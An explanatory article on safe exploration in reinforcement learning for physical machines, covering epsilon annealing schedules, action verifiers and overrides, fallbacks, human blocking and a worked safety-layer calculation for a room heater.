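# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for physical systems: falling exploration rates, overrides and state-dependent action bounds

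## Why is trial and error dangerous on a physical machine?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control something by acting on it and observing what happens. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Because it isn't given the correct actions, it has to explore, which means choosing some actions to learn about them rather than because they look best now. A bad exploratory action in a computer game means restarting the game, but on a physical machine it can overheat a motor, stop a production line or snap a robot's leg. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn while rarely or never causing such failures.

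### The vocabulary, on one heater

In reinforcement learning, an agent might control an electric heater in a room. Every ten minutes it reads the *state*, here the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and picks an *action*, the heater's power for the next ten minutes, from 0 to 2,000 watts. The *reward* might be minus the difference in degrees between the room temperature and 20 °C, which *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives as the conventional winter setting. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions.

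What the room does next is a matter of physics. The simplest model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe treats the room as a single store of heat. Without its terms for sunshine and for the warmth of people and appliances, it reads:

C · dT/dt = (T₀ − T)/R + P

T is the room temperature, T₀ the outdoor temperature and P the heater's power. C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and R is the walls' resistance to heat flow. Suppose R is 0.01 degrees per watt, C is 3 million joules per degree and the heater's full power is 2,000 watts. When it is 5 °C outdoors and 20 °C indoors, the walls lose 1,500 watts, so ten minutes at full power warm the room by a tenth of a degree. If the heater stays at full power, the room eventually reaches 25 °C, or 35 °C when it is 15 °C outdoors. The agent knows none of this at the start and has to learn it by heating the room.

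A problem of this form, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps on chance), is a *Markov decision process*. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards count for less, because the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. An agent with accurate values for the best policy could always take the action with the highest value. While its estimates are poor, it has to try other actions too. The simplest method, *epsilon-greedy*, takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

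Many methods store each experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so data from ten minutes of slow heating can be used for many updates. When the action is continuous, such as a number of watts, the agent cannot compare the values of all actions one by one. *Actor-critic* methods instead learn two functions, a critic that estimates the values of actions and an actor that proposes actions and is trained to favour those with higher estimates.

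An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that chooses the actions, including its random choices. An off-policy method learns about one policy from actions that another policy chose, so it can keep using old entries in a replay buffer.

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, tested an on-policy and an off-policy method on a real four-legged robot weighing 1.2 kilograms. The on-policy method, epsilon-greedy SARSA(λ), made a decision every half second with epsilon at 0.255, so about 2,450 of the 9,600 decisions in an 80-minute trial were random. The off-policy method, soft actor-critic, began with purely random movement. They cut this phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes) to reduce the risk of damage and start learning sooner. The robot learned to walk within roughly an hour with either method. Along the way, a leg broke (a missing screw may have contributed),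 the feet wore into holes, and dust from the wooden floor changed the friction under them.

The robot survived this because Lupu and colleagues had fitted motors larger than the task needed and chosen joint limits that keep the legs from hitting each other. They warn that more complex robots could need much more effort. The owner of an existing boiler or press usually cannot redesign it around a learning algorithm.

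### Infeasible actions, violations and kinds of limit

An *infeasible action* is one that the machine cannot carry out, or one that would break an operating limit. A 2,000-watt heater can never carry out a command for 3,000 watts. Other actions are infeasible only in some states. Suppose the heater is in a room of medicines that must stay below 28 °C, and it is 15 °C outdoors. Ten minutes at full power is ordinary when the room is at 20 °C, but infeasible at 27.9 °C because it would take the room over the limit. A *violation* is the event in which a limit is broken, here when the room passes 28 °C. Either can happen without the other. The 3,000-watt command does no harm if the heater just delivers 2,000, and a sunny afternoon can push the room past 28 °C with the heater off. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between input constraints,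 such as the limits of a motor, and state constraints, which limit the states in which the system may operate.

Some limits must hold at every step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the examples of torque on a robot's joints, voltage in a power grid and pressure in a chemical plant. Exceeding such a limit once can ruin the hardware or cause an explosion, and staying within it at every other step does not undo the damage.

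Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser condition, the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent maximises reward subject to a limit d on the expected total cost:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

If we ignore discounting and set the cost to 1 for every ten-minute step above 28 °C, with d equal to 2 per day, a policy that overheats the room for two steps every day meets the limit. So does a policy that never overheats the room on 49 days out of 50 but leaves the medicines above 28 °C for a hundred steps, nearly 17 hours, on the remaining day. Such a limit may be acceptable when the cost is wear or electricity, but it is useless when one bad day destroys the stock. Brunke and colleagues accordingly put limits on expected cost at the lowest of their three levels of safety, where the method only encourages the system to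 respect its constraints. At the middle level each constraint holds with a set probability, and at the top level it holds at every step.

A further gap is that the inequality defines an acceptable policy but doesn't constrain the agent's behavior while it learns one. In a common family of algorithms, as Kushwaha and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a penalty λ for each unit of cost, and the algorithm raises λ only after the measured cost exceeds d. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) describes a similar problem with constrained methods: where costs are rare, the agent must visit unsafe states before it can estimate those costs well.

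### Mistakes that nothing can undo

How much a violation matters depends on whether the agent can recover from it. If the room reaches 29 °C on a cool day, the agent can switch the heater off and the temperature falls again. But suppose the heater has a one-shot thermal fuse, which melts if the heating element gets too hot. Once the fuse has melted, every action delivers 0 watts, and the agent cannot restore the heater.

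*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a Markov decision process *ergodic* if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Exploration algorithms with proven guarantees tend to assume ergodicity. They typically add a bonus to the reward for actions whose results are still uncertain. One of them, R-MAX, makes the bonus as large as the highest reward in the problem, so the agent seeks out whatever it does not know until little remains unknown. If every state has a way back, each bad discovery does limited harm. This reasoning fails for a heater with a fuse, because overheating the element also has an unknown result and so earns the bonus, but the agent cannot recover from a blown fuse.

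Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before they had explored any reasonable amount. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, cannot recover from a crash by itself. In their simulation of a rover on real Martian terrain data, the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Using the ordinary exploration method, it soon drove into a crater and could not get out.

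Their own remedy is to allow only policies that are safe at level δ, meaning that whenever someone calls off the exploration, the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such policies exist is NP-hard in general, so they enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The return plan must also work given what the agent knows at that moment. In their example, two maps are equally likely, and each has a way back, but by a different road. Going out is unsafe even though a return route certainly exists, because the agent would not know which road to take.

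*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simple example. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone periodically resets it to the start. Some analyses compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent that chose the bad action loses nothing, because all its remaining options are equally poor.

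The agent therefore needs knowledge from outside its own trials. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. When the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the rate of questions can fall towards zero without making catastrophe nearly certain.

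Simulators are also a popular source of outside knowledge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), an agent that sets the water temperature and valve openings in a house trains on a simulated copy of the building before it controls the real one. This moves much of the trial and error off the machine, but only to the extent that the copy is accurate. Lupu and colleagues transferred ten policies from simulation to their robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. In earlier experiments, some policies had earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet very fast, which the real robot could not reproduce.

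### Why a penalty comes too late

An obvious cheap protection is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever the machine breaks a limit. The trouble shows in the rule by which Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, revises its action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The penalty can enter only through r, which the agent receives after an action has run. Until the first violation, no reward in the replay buffer contains a penalty, so the agent learns exactly what it would have learned without one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the general point about model-free agents, which learn without a model of how the machine responds. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic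 action only after trying it or one like it.

Starting the penalty at 26 °C instead of 28 °C gives the agent an earlier warning to learn from, which helps when the temperature rises slowly. This relies on the designer already knowing which temperatures are dangerous, and it doesn't prevent the agent from continuing to heat.

A larger penalty does not help with the first violation either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large a penalty must be to make safe actions more valuable than unsafe ones when an unsafe state is permanent and the agent receives the penalty on every later step. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The agent can collect at most 1 per step until then, while a safe course never earns less than 0. Safe actions therefore have the higher value once the penalty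 exceeds (1 − γᴴ)/γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.7 for H = 100. Penalties above these modest thresholds ensure that the *optimal* action values rank safe actions above unsafe ones, but the agent cannot compute those values without knowing how the machine responds.

In simulation experiments, agents penalised for violations kept committing them, so an operator may not be able to count on an agent learning to stop after one or a few. Saunders and colleagues declared certain events in three Atari video games catastrophic, and in two of the games they set the penalty higher than anything an agent could win in an episode. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the neural network forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone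 after a long spell of good behaviour, and the agent had to enter the zone again to relearn. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every penalty size tried, while a layer that corrected the actions before they ran kept violations at zero.

The penalty is also hard to tune. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a low penalty often led to policies that broke the constraint, while a high one often stopped the agent from learning the task. In the paper's simulated car race, the cost limit was zero, and exploration always exceeded it at first.

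Penalties can still be useful alongside a mechanism that stops unsafe actions. If the mechanism corrects an action before it reaches the machine, the correction can trigger the penalty, so the agent is penalized without a violation occurring. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes this arrangement and notes that the penalty alone does not enforce safety during training.

Three schemes limit exploration directly. Annealing lowers epsilon, the probability of a random action, or the size of the exploration noise as training proceeds, so random actions become rarer or smaller. An override replaces a proposed action before it runs if a verifier rejects it. The verifier checks every proposed action and may be a rule, a model, a trained classifier or a person. State-dependent action bounds limit the agent to a range of actions that changes with the machine's state and may narrow after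 an infeasible action.

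## How does a falling exploration rate work together with overrides?

A random action can harm a machine only if the agent explores at that step, the action it draws is infeasible, and nothing stops the action before it runs. The probabilities of these three conditions multiply, so we can calculate how much annealing and overrides each reduce the risk.

### Linear, exponential and 1/t schedules

Let εₜ be the value of epsilon at step t. A schedule sets how εₜ falls during training. The *greedy* action is the one with the highest estimated value.

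A linear schedule subtracts the same amount at every step until epsilon reaches a floor. The reinforcement learning library in Ray, an open-source software framework, by default lowers epsilon from 1 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps and then holds it there:

εₜ = 1 − 0.95 · t/100,000 for t up to 100,000, and 0.05 afterwards

An exponential schedule multiplies epsilon by a constant below 1 at every step. The control algorithm in *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) starts at 0.5 and multiplies by 0.99, so epsilon drops below 0.005 within 460 steps. The epsilon values over all steps sum to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so the agent takes about 50 exploratory actions however long it runs.

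A 1/t schedule sets εₜ = 1/t. It falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and its sum grows without limit.

### How many infeasible actions get through

Let qₜ be the share of random actions that are infeasible in the agent's state at step t. The expected number of infeasible random actions over T steps is

N = ε₁q₁ + ε₂q₂ + … + ε_T q_T

If a verifier checks every random action and misses a fraction m of the infeasible ones, mN of them still reach the machine.

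This worked example uses Ray's default schedule and assumes that 4% of random actions are infeasible at every step. The counts do not come from an experiment. Epsilon averages 0.525 as it falls from 1 to 0.05, so the first 100,000 steps contain 52,500 random actions, of which 2,100 are infeasible. Another 900,000 steps at 0.05 add 45,000 random actions, of which 1,800 are infeasible. The later phase therefore produces almost as many infeasible actions as the first, despite its low exploration rate. A verifier that misses one infeasible action in 100 would reduce the two counts to about 21 and 18.

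Annealing alone could also cut the total from 3,900 to 39, but only if the agent took fewer than 1,000 random actions in a million steps, an average epsilon of about 0.001. With the verifier, the agent still explores on 97,500 steps.

Whether 39 missed infeasible actions are acceptable depends on the machine. For a robot that chooses an action twice a second, like the four-legged one that Lupu and colleagues trained, a million steps last nearly six days. Thirty-nine brief stoppages in that time might be tolerable. If a single infeasible action can destroy the robot, a verifier with a 1% miss rate is far too unreliable. To have a 95% chance of catching every infeasible action in the million steps, it could miss only about one in 76,000 of them.

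A 1/t schedule produces far fewer infeasible actions. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, so the agent takes about 14 random actions on average in a million steps. If 4% of random actions are infeasible, fewer than one of these would be infeasible on average, even without a verifier.

The example assumes that the infeasible share stays constant. In the medicine room on a 15 °C day, however, no heater setting is infeasible at 20 °C, while about a tenth of the power range is infeasible at 27.9 °C and about a third just below the limit. If the agent learns to run the room hot, the infeasible share rises as epsilon falls. The example also assumes that the verifier's misses are independent, but a sensor that reads low can make the verifier miss the same action every time. It assumes that a feasible replacement always exists. Finally, it counts only random actions, which assumes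 that greedy actions are never infeasible.

### Why epsilon cannot simply fall faster

Despite the safety of 1/t, some people use a linear schedule with a floor because the agent has to learn from its random actions, and the proofs that it will learn the best policy require a great many of them.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave two conditions for exploration, together called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must try each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices must become greedy in the limit. Under these and some technical conditions, both SARSA and Q-learning converge to the best policy. The first condition holds if the probabilities of choosing each action sum to infinity over all visits to a state. An exponential schedule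 for epsilon fails this test because its sum is finite. If the agent has not found the best action by the time epsilon is close to zero, it may never find it.

The plain 1/t schedule has an infinite sum, but it can fail too. If the agent can discover an action only by taking two random actions in a row, the expected number of times this happens is 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + …, which adds up to only 1 even if training never ends. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by setting epsilon separately for each state, to c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent still explores freely in a state it has rarely seen, even late in training.

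This fix brings back most of the infeasible actions. Suppose the agent takes a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 states, visiting each one 100 times. With c just below 1, it takes about 5.2 random actions per state, or 52,000 in all. If 4% of these are infeasible, that makes about 2,100 infeasible actions, the same number as in the early phase of the linear schedule. The plain 1/t schedule produced few infeasible actions because it took only 14 random actions, which explored almost nothing.

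Taken literally, the condition also requires the agent to keep trying infeasible actions forever. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that exploring will sometimes turn out badly for a robot in a dangerous environment. They also assume in their proofs that the problem is ergodic, which is false for a machine that can break beyond repair.

An override can avoid the conflict. If the verifier's verdict depends only on the state and the action, removing the rejected actions leaves a smaller Markov decision process. The agent can keep trying every remaining action indefinitely, and the same theory can apply to the smaller problem, provided that the agent also ignores the rejected actions when it estimates future rewards. The agent then finds the best policy that uses only permitted actions. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good action, more training will not recover the lost reward.

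These theorems cover only finite problems in which the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. In large or continuous problems, epsilon-greedy loses the guarantee, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. Most physical machines present such problems, so engineers have to choose a schedule by experiment, and the results depend on the task.

*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) compared fixed values of epsilon between 0.01 and 0.1 in a small numerical test. Lower values slowed convergence but gave a better final policy, and with no exploration the algorithm did not converge. *Model-Free Adaptive Optimal Control of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Manufacturing Processes using Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that low exploration was enough in simulated deep drawing, a process that presses sheet metal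 into a shape. Over the first 250 episodes, agents with epsilon at 0.1 earned an average reward of 5.03, against 4.69 at 0.4. Over the last 250, the averages were closer, at 5.95 and 5.89. The paper cautions that more complex processes may need more exploration.

Theoretical results for a simpler problem, where actions affect only the immediate reward, also support a slower decline than 1/t. *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning* (2021) considers schedules of the form 1/tᵖ and finds that its upper bound on lost reward shrinks fastest when p = 1/3. Over a million steps, that schedule produces about 15,000 random actions, roughly a thousand times as many as 1/t.

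Annealing can also change which risks an on-policy agent takes, because the agent takes into account the harm its own random actions can do. Singh and colleagues show this in an example with three states, one of which has a heavily penalised action. Moving towards that state is best when the agent never explores (a value of 75.8, against 74.9 for staying away), but staying away is better when half of all actions are exploratory (58.8 against 58.6). An agent that stays away from the state early in training may therefore move towards it as epsilon falls.

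### Safe epsilon-greedy, step by step

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, built the check into epsilon-greedy itself. Their verifier is a set of hand-written rules about where objects are relative to the agent. In the video game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above. The algorithm has two variants, Guided Exploration and Full Guidance, and runs as follows at each step:

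1. The program reads the positions of nearby objects and turns them into relations such as "close" and "north of the agent".
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with epsilon.
3. If the number is below epsilon, the program checks all available actions against the rules and picks one at random from those that pass.
4. Otherwise it selects the action with the highest estimated value. Guided Exploration executes this action without a check. Full Guidance checks it and, if it breaks a rule, replaces it with a random action from those that pass.
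5. The executed action and its result go into the replay buffer for further training.

In step 4, Full Guidance replaces a rejected greedy action with one drawn at random, not with the next best one. The agent therefore keeps acting randomly wherever its preferred action fails the check, even after epsilon has reached zero, so annealing controls only part of the exploration rate. If the rules reject a tenth of the greedy actions, an agent with epsilon at 0.05 takes a random action on about 14.5% of its steps.

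### What happens when greedy actions go unchecked

Under Guided Exploration, the program checks each action with probability epsilon. At the start of a linear schedule it checks every action, but once epsilon reaches 0.05 it checks only one in twenty. Annealing therefore reduces protection along with exploration. This would be reasonable if the agent had learned by then to avoid every infeasible action, but Nikonova and colleagues warn that it may still choose an unsafe one in a state it has not seen before.

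In the example of a million steps, the agent takes about 902,500 greedy actions. If one in a thousand of these is infeasible, that adds about 900 infeasible actions to the 39 random ones that the verifier misses. If the verifier also checked greedy actions, with the same 1% miss rate, it would miss about 9 of the 900.

Keeping random actions feasible may make greedy actions more likely to be infeasible, because an agent that never tries an infeasible action gets no evidence that it is bad. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, explain that the estimated values then don't distinguish safe actions from risky ones, so the agent can overvalue actions it has never taken. They trained agents on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes to avoid, without letting them visit a hole. Standard Q-learning overestimated values near the holes.

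This can go badly wrong with the heater from the first section, whose reward is the negative of the distance from 20 °C and so is never above zero. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. If the permitted actions keep the room about 2 degrees off target and the discount factor is 0.9, their estimates settle near −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Guided Exploration never draws the infeasible actions at random, so their estimates stay at 0, above those of the permitted actions, and the greedy step eventually picks one of them.

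Full Guidance closes this gap for dangers that its rules can recognise. An earlier method, in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), combines annealing with a permanent check by using two kinds of rule. Acceleration rules suggest good actions, and the algorithm applies them with a probability that falls exponentially, so that the neural network gradually takes over. Safety rules apply with probability 1 throughout and replace any action they classify as dangerous. This division also makes sense on a physical machine, because a motor's torque limit stays the same even if the agent no longer needs advice about good actions.

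The software can still let random exploration choose a blocked action. Ray's code excludes an action from random draws if its estimated value is minus infinity, so a verifier can block an action by assigning it that value, which also stops the greedy policy from choosing it. But when an action has several parts, such as a valve position and a pump speed, a published version of the PyTorch code draws random actions from the full range, including blocked ones. A comment in the code lists masking as work still to do. Testing only the greedy policy would not reveal the problem.

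### When no action passes the check

For the random choice in steps 3 and 4, Nikonova and colleagues' program draws from the actions that pass the rules. If none pass, it draws from all actions with equal probability.

When every available action fails the check, the program picks one at random, so it is certain to execute an action that the verifier rejected. The random choice also doesn't favor the least harmful action. Suppose a sunny afternoon is about to push the medicine room past 28 °C whatever the heater does, so every setting fails the check. Switching the heater off would do the least damage, but with eleven settings from 0 to 2,000 watts, the program would choose "off" only one time in eleven. If Full Guidance has rejected a greedy choice of "off", it may even replace it with full power.

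In a video game, this exception keeps the program running, and the worst result is a lost life. Designers of systems for physical equipment have chosen other fallbacks. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that also uses a variant of epsilon-greedy and chooses from the actions that meet its constraints. If no action meets them, the agent hands control back to the existing controller. In *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026), an AI model proposes voltages and other settings for an instrument, and an independent check rejects any proposal that breaks a device limit, changes a setting too fast or falls in a region where the instrument has broken down before. If the check rejects every proposal, the system calls an operator.

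A designer can also reserve an action for emergencies. The simulated ship in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) has 49 actions, one of which is an emergency manoeuvre. In an emergency the agent may take only that action.

All these fallbacks need something that works when the agent has no options of its own left. For a heater, this may be as simple as a switch. A robot in mid-stride has no equivalent, because cutting power to its motors makes it fall.

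### Results in five games

Nikonova and colleagues tested the algorithm in Crossroad, a small road-crossing game of their own, and in four Atari games: Freeway, Frostbite, Ms-Pacman and Space Invaders. The dangers are cars, water, ghosts and bullets. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, on its own, under Guided Exploration and under Full Guidance. Only the rule for choosing actions differed. The table gives the highest reward each agent reached in 25,000 episodes of training, along with scores for random play, humans and an earlier DQN that learned from screen images over 50 million frames.

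| Agent | Crossroad | Freeway | Frostbite | Ms-Pacman | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no check | −0.8 | 27.3 | 358 | 2,780 | 1,155 |
| Guided Exploration | 1.0 | 28.9 | 490 | 3,558 | 1,470 |
| Full Guidance | 1.0 | 30.5 | 470 | 3,820 | 1,670 |
| Random play | −1.0 | 0 | 65.2 | 307.3 | 148 |
| DQN from images | – | 30.3 | 328.3 | 2,311 | 1,449.7 |
| Human | 1.0 | 29.6 | 4,334.7 | 6,951.6 | 1,668.7 |

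Both variants beat the unchecked DQN in every game. With Full Guidance, the gain ranged from 12% in Freeway to 45% in Space Invaders. In Crossroad, the unchecked DQN failed to learn, while both checked agents reached the maximum score. They were ahead from the first episode because the rules protected them before they had learned anything. Checking the greedy actions as well raised the score further in three games and lowered it slightly in Frostbite. These are peak scores with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

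The rules also reduced deaths and collisions during training in all five games, though only slightly in some. Nikonova and colleagues chart these counts relative to the unchecked agent's, which shows the improvement but not how many failures an engineer should expect. Deaths never fell to zero, which they attribute mainly to the rules looking only one step ahead. In Ms-Pacman, for example, an agent may have to plan several moves ahead to avoid being trapped by ghosts.

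Another experiment tested whether a negative reward would work as well. In a version of Crossroad that gives a reward of 1 for crossing and 0 otherwise, one agent received an extra −1 for each collision. It did no better than the checked agents, or even a plain DQN without the penalty. The experiment covered only one game and one penalty size.

In a final small test, Nikonova and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules for Crossroad with a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained to label states as safe or unsafe. Before each random action, the program used a model of the game to find the next state and the classifier to label it. An agent with this check learned almost exactly as fast as one with the hand-written rules. On a machine, however, the designer would first need a model that predicts the next state correctly and examples of unsafe states to train the classifier.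 Collecting those examples on the machine itself would require letting it fail.

### What the games leave out

The game experiments show that the algorithm can work when the verifier has nearly perfect information. The program read object positions from the game's memory, so it didn't have to handle sensor noise or delay. It chose from a short list of moves, whereas a physical machine may have a continuous range of torques or temperatures. The dangers were obvious to anyone who had played the game, and a person could write them down in a few rules. For a chemical reactor or a worn gearbox, the engineer may not know exactly where the dangerous region begins.

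Nikonova and colleagues also picked games that favour the method, because an agent has to play them safely to win, and they suggest that this may partly explain the higher scores. On a production line, however, a press may make more parts per hour when it runs close to its pressure limit, so a strict verifier would protect the press but lower output. The faster learning in the games is therefore weak evidence that a verifier would speed up learning on such a machine.

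### Later tests of the same idea

Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, applied the idea to a simulated highway, with the surrounding traffic taken from drone recordings of a German motorway. The agent can keep its lane or change to the left or right. Rules remove any lane change that would leave the road or enter an occupied space. The agent makes both its random and greedy choices from the remaining actions. If the rules remove its preferred action, the greedy choice is the best remaining action, not a random one. Keeping the lane is always allowed because separate rules control the speed, so the agent always has a permitted action.

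Epsilon began at 0.1 and fell linearly to 0.001. Even 0.1 is high for highway driving, because a drive along the 840-metre track takes about 600 steps and would therefore include about 60 random choices. Over 1,500 training episodes, the agent with rules received no penalty for a collision or for leaving the road. The agent without rules averaged a penalty of 60.1 per episode for leaving the road. Since the largest possible penalty was 100 and leaving the road ended the episode, at least 60% of its episodes must have ended that way. The rewards of the agent with rules settled after about 500 episodes, compared with about 970 for the other agent.

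The result is cleaner than the one from the games because the check covers every action and always leaves one available. The simulator still made the task easier by giving the rules the exact position and speed of every vehicle. Both agents also used the rule-based speed control, so neither had to learn how to brake. But the recorded cars made the task harder because they could not react to the agent and sometimes drove into it from behind. Sharifi and colleagues blame this for most of the collisions when they later tested the agent without its rules.

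Lim and colleagues close the greedy gap in another way. During training, a separate behaviour policy chooses all the actions. When actions are discrete, this is an epsilon-greedy policy restricted to safe actions. The agent learns from the results but does not act on its own value estimates until training ends. The learning rule also biases those estimates towards actions the behaviour policy tends to take, so that untried actions do not look attractive. Over five runs on FrozenLake, the agents learned faster than standard Q-learning and ended up performing better than the policy that gathered their data.

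This approach needs a controller that is already safe and varied enough to learn from. Lim and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy stays within the safe set, but concede that in practice it may leave the set with a small probability. Their method performed poorly on the continuous version of CartPole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, when it had to infer the behaviour policy from recorded data.

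*UniIntervene++* (2026) applies the same principle to robot learning. A scheduler chooses among several ways of controlling a robot, not all of which are available in every state. A mask removes the unavailable ones from the random choice, the greedy choice and the estimate of future reward that the scheduler learns from. Sharifi and colleagues did not restrict that estimate, so their learning rule still took the maximum over all actions, including those that the rules would have blocked.

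*Computational Discovery of Energy-Efficient Heat Treatment for Microstructure Design* (2022) changes how the agent draws its random actions. The agent can raise or lower the temperature of a metal or end the treatment. When these actions were equally likely, it ended the treatment too early and too often. If one action in four ends a process, a fully random agent gets through 20 steps only about 0.3% of the time. The paper's "cautious epsilon-greedy" gives the action that ends the treatment a lower probability than the others, so that the agent sees longer treatments. A designer could do the same for an action that is permitted but causes wear.

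Independent random actions can damage a machine even when each one is feasible, because a motor may have to reverse direction from one step to the next. In *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, Koryakovskiy argues that a time-correlated strategy, in which each exploratory action resembles the one before, is safer than epsilon-greedy for learning on a physical robot. A verifier that checks each action in isolation would not prevent this damage. The instrument controller described above guards against it by limiting how far a setting may change between shots.

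## How is an action checked before it runs, and how far ahead does the check hold?

A check may cover only the next tenth of a second or everything that follows. A short check needs less knowledge, but it can pass an action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

### Human blocking

In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, the verifier was a person who watched the agent play and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. After about four hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. The person only had to recognise dangerous actions, so nobody had to write rules or model the game.

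The classifier prevented all of the simple catastrophes. It also reduced the more complicated ones, but the agent found situations where the classifier failed. If the agent gets reward in such a situation, it learns to return there. The classifier can therefore miss far more often in use than it does on the person's recorded decisions.

The other limit is human labour. Suppose the classifier needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the person takes a second to judge each action. The person then has to judge a million actions, which takes about 280 hours. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of labour in more demanding environments. On a physical machine, the person may also be too slow. A cart moving at 10 m/s travels 5 metres during a half-second decision.

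### The safety layer

When actions are continuous, a verifier can calculate the smallest change that would make an unacceptable action acceptable, instead of only rejecting it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* does this with a *safety layer*, a short calculation between the agent's policy and the machine.

The method needs a measured quantity for each limit, such as a temperature that must stay below 28 °C. Let cᵢ(s) be the value of quantity i in state s, and Cᵢ its limit. A small neural network takes the state and produces a list of coefficients gᵢ(s), one for each part of the action a. The model then predicts the quantity one step later:

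cᵢ(s′) ≈ cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a

The coefficients can change with the state in complicated ways, but in any one state the prediction is linear in the action. The method trains the network to minimise the squared difference between predicted and measured values over recorded steps. Training needs only the state, the action and the next state, so it can use old operating logs even if nobody knows how the previous controller chose its actions.

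If the agent proposes the action a₀, the layer looks for the closest action that meets every limit:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ for every i

With one limit, the acceptable actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest way to that boundary runs at right angles to it, in the direction of gᵢ(s). The corrected action is therefore a₀ − λᵢgᵢ(s), and setting its predicted value equal to the limit gives the size of the step:

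λᵢ = max(0, [cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a₀ − Cᵢ] / [gᵢ(s)·gᵢ(s)])

If the proposed action already meets the limit, λᵢ is zero and the layer changes nothing. When there are several limits, the layer calculates λᵢ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λᵢ.

The medicine room is at 27.9 °C on a 15 °C day. A heater power of 1,290 watts would hold it there, so the action is the power above 1,290 watts. Each extra watt warms the room by 0.0002 °C in ten minutes. The agent proposes full power, 710 watts above the steady level, and the model predicts 28.042 °C, which is 0.042 °C over the 28 °C limit. Therefore λ = 0.042/0.0002² = 1,050,000, and the correction is 1,050,000 × 0.0002 = 210 watts. The heater runs at 1,790 watts and the room reaches exactly 28 °C.

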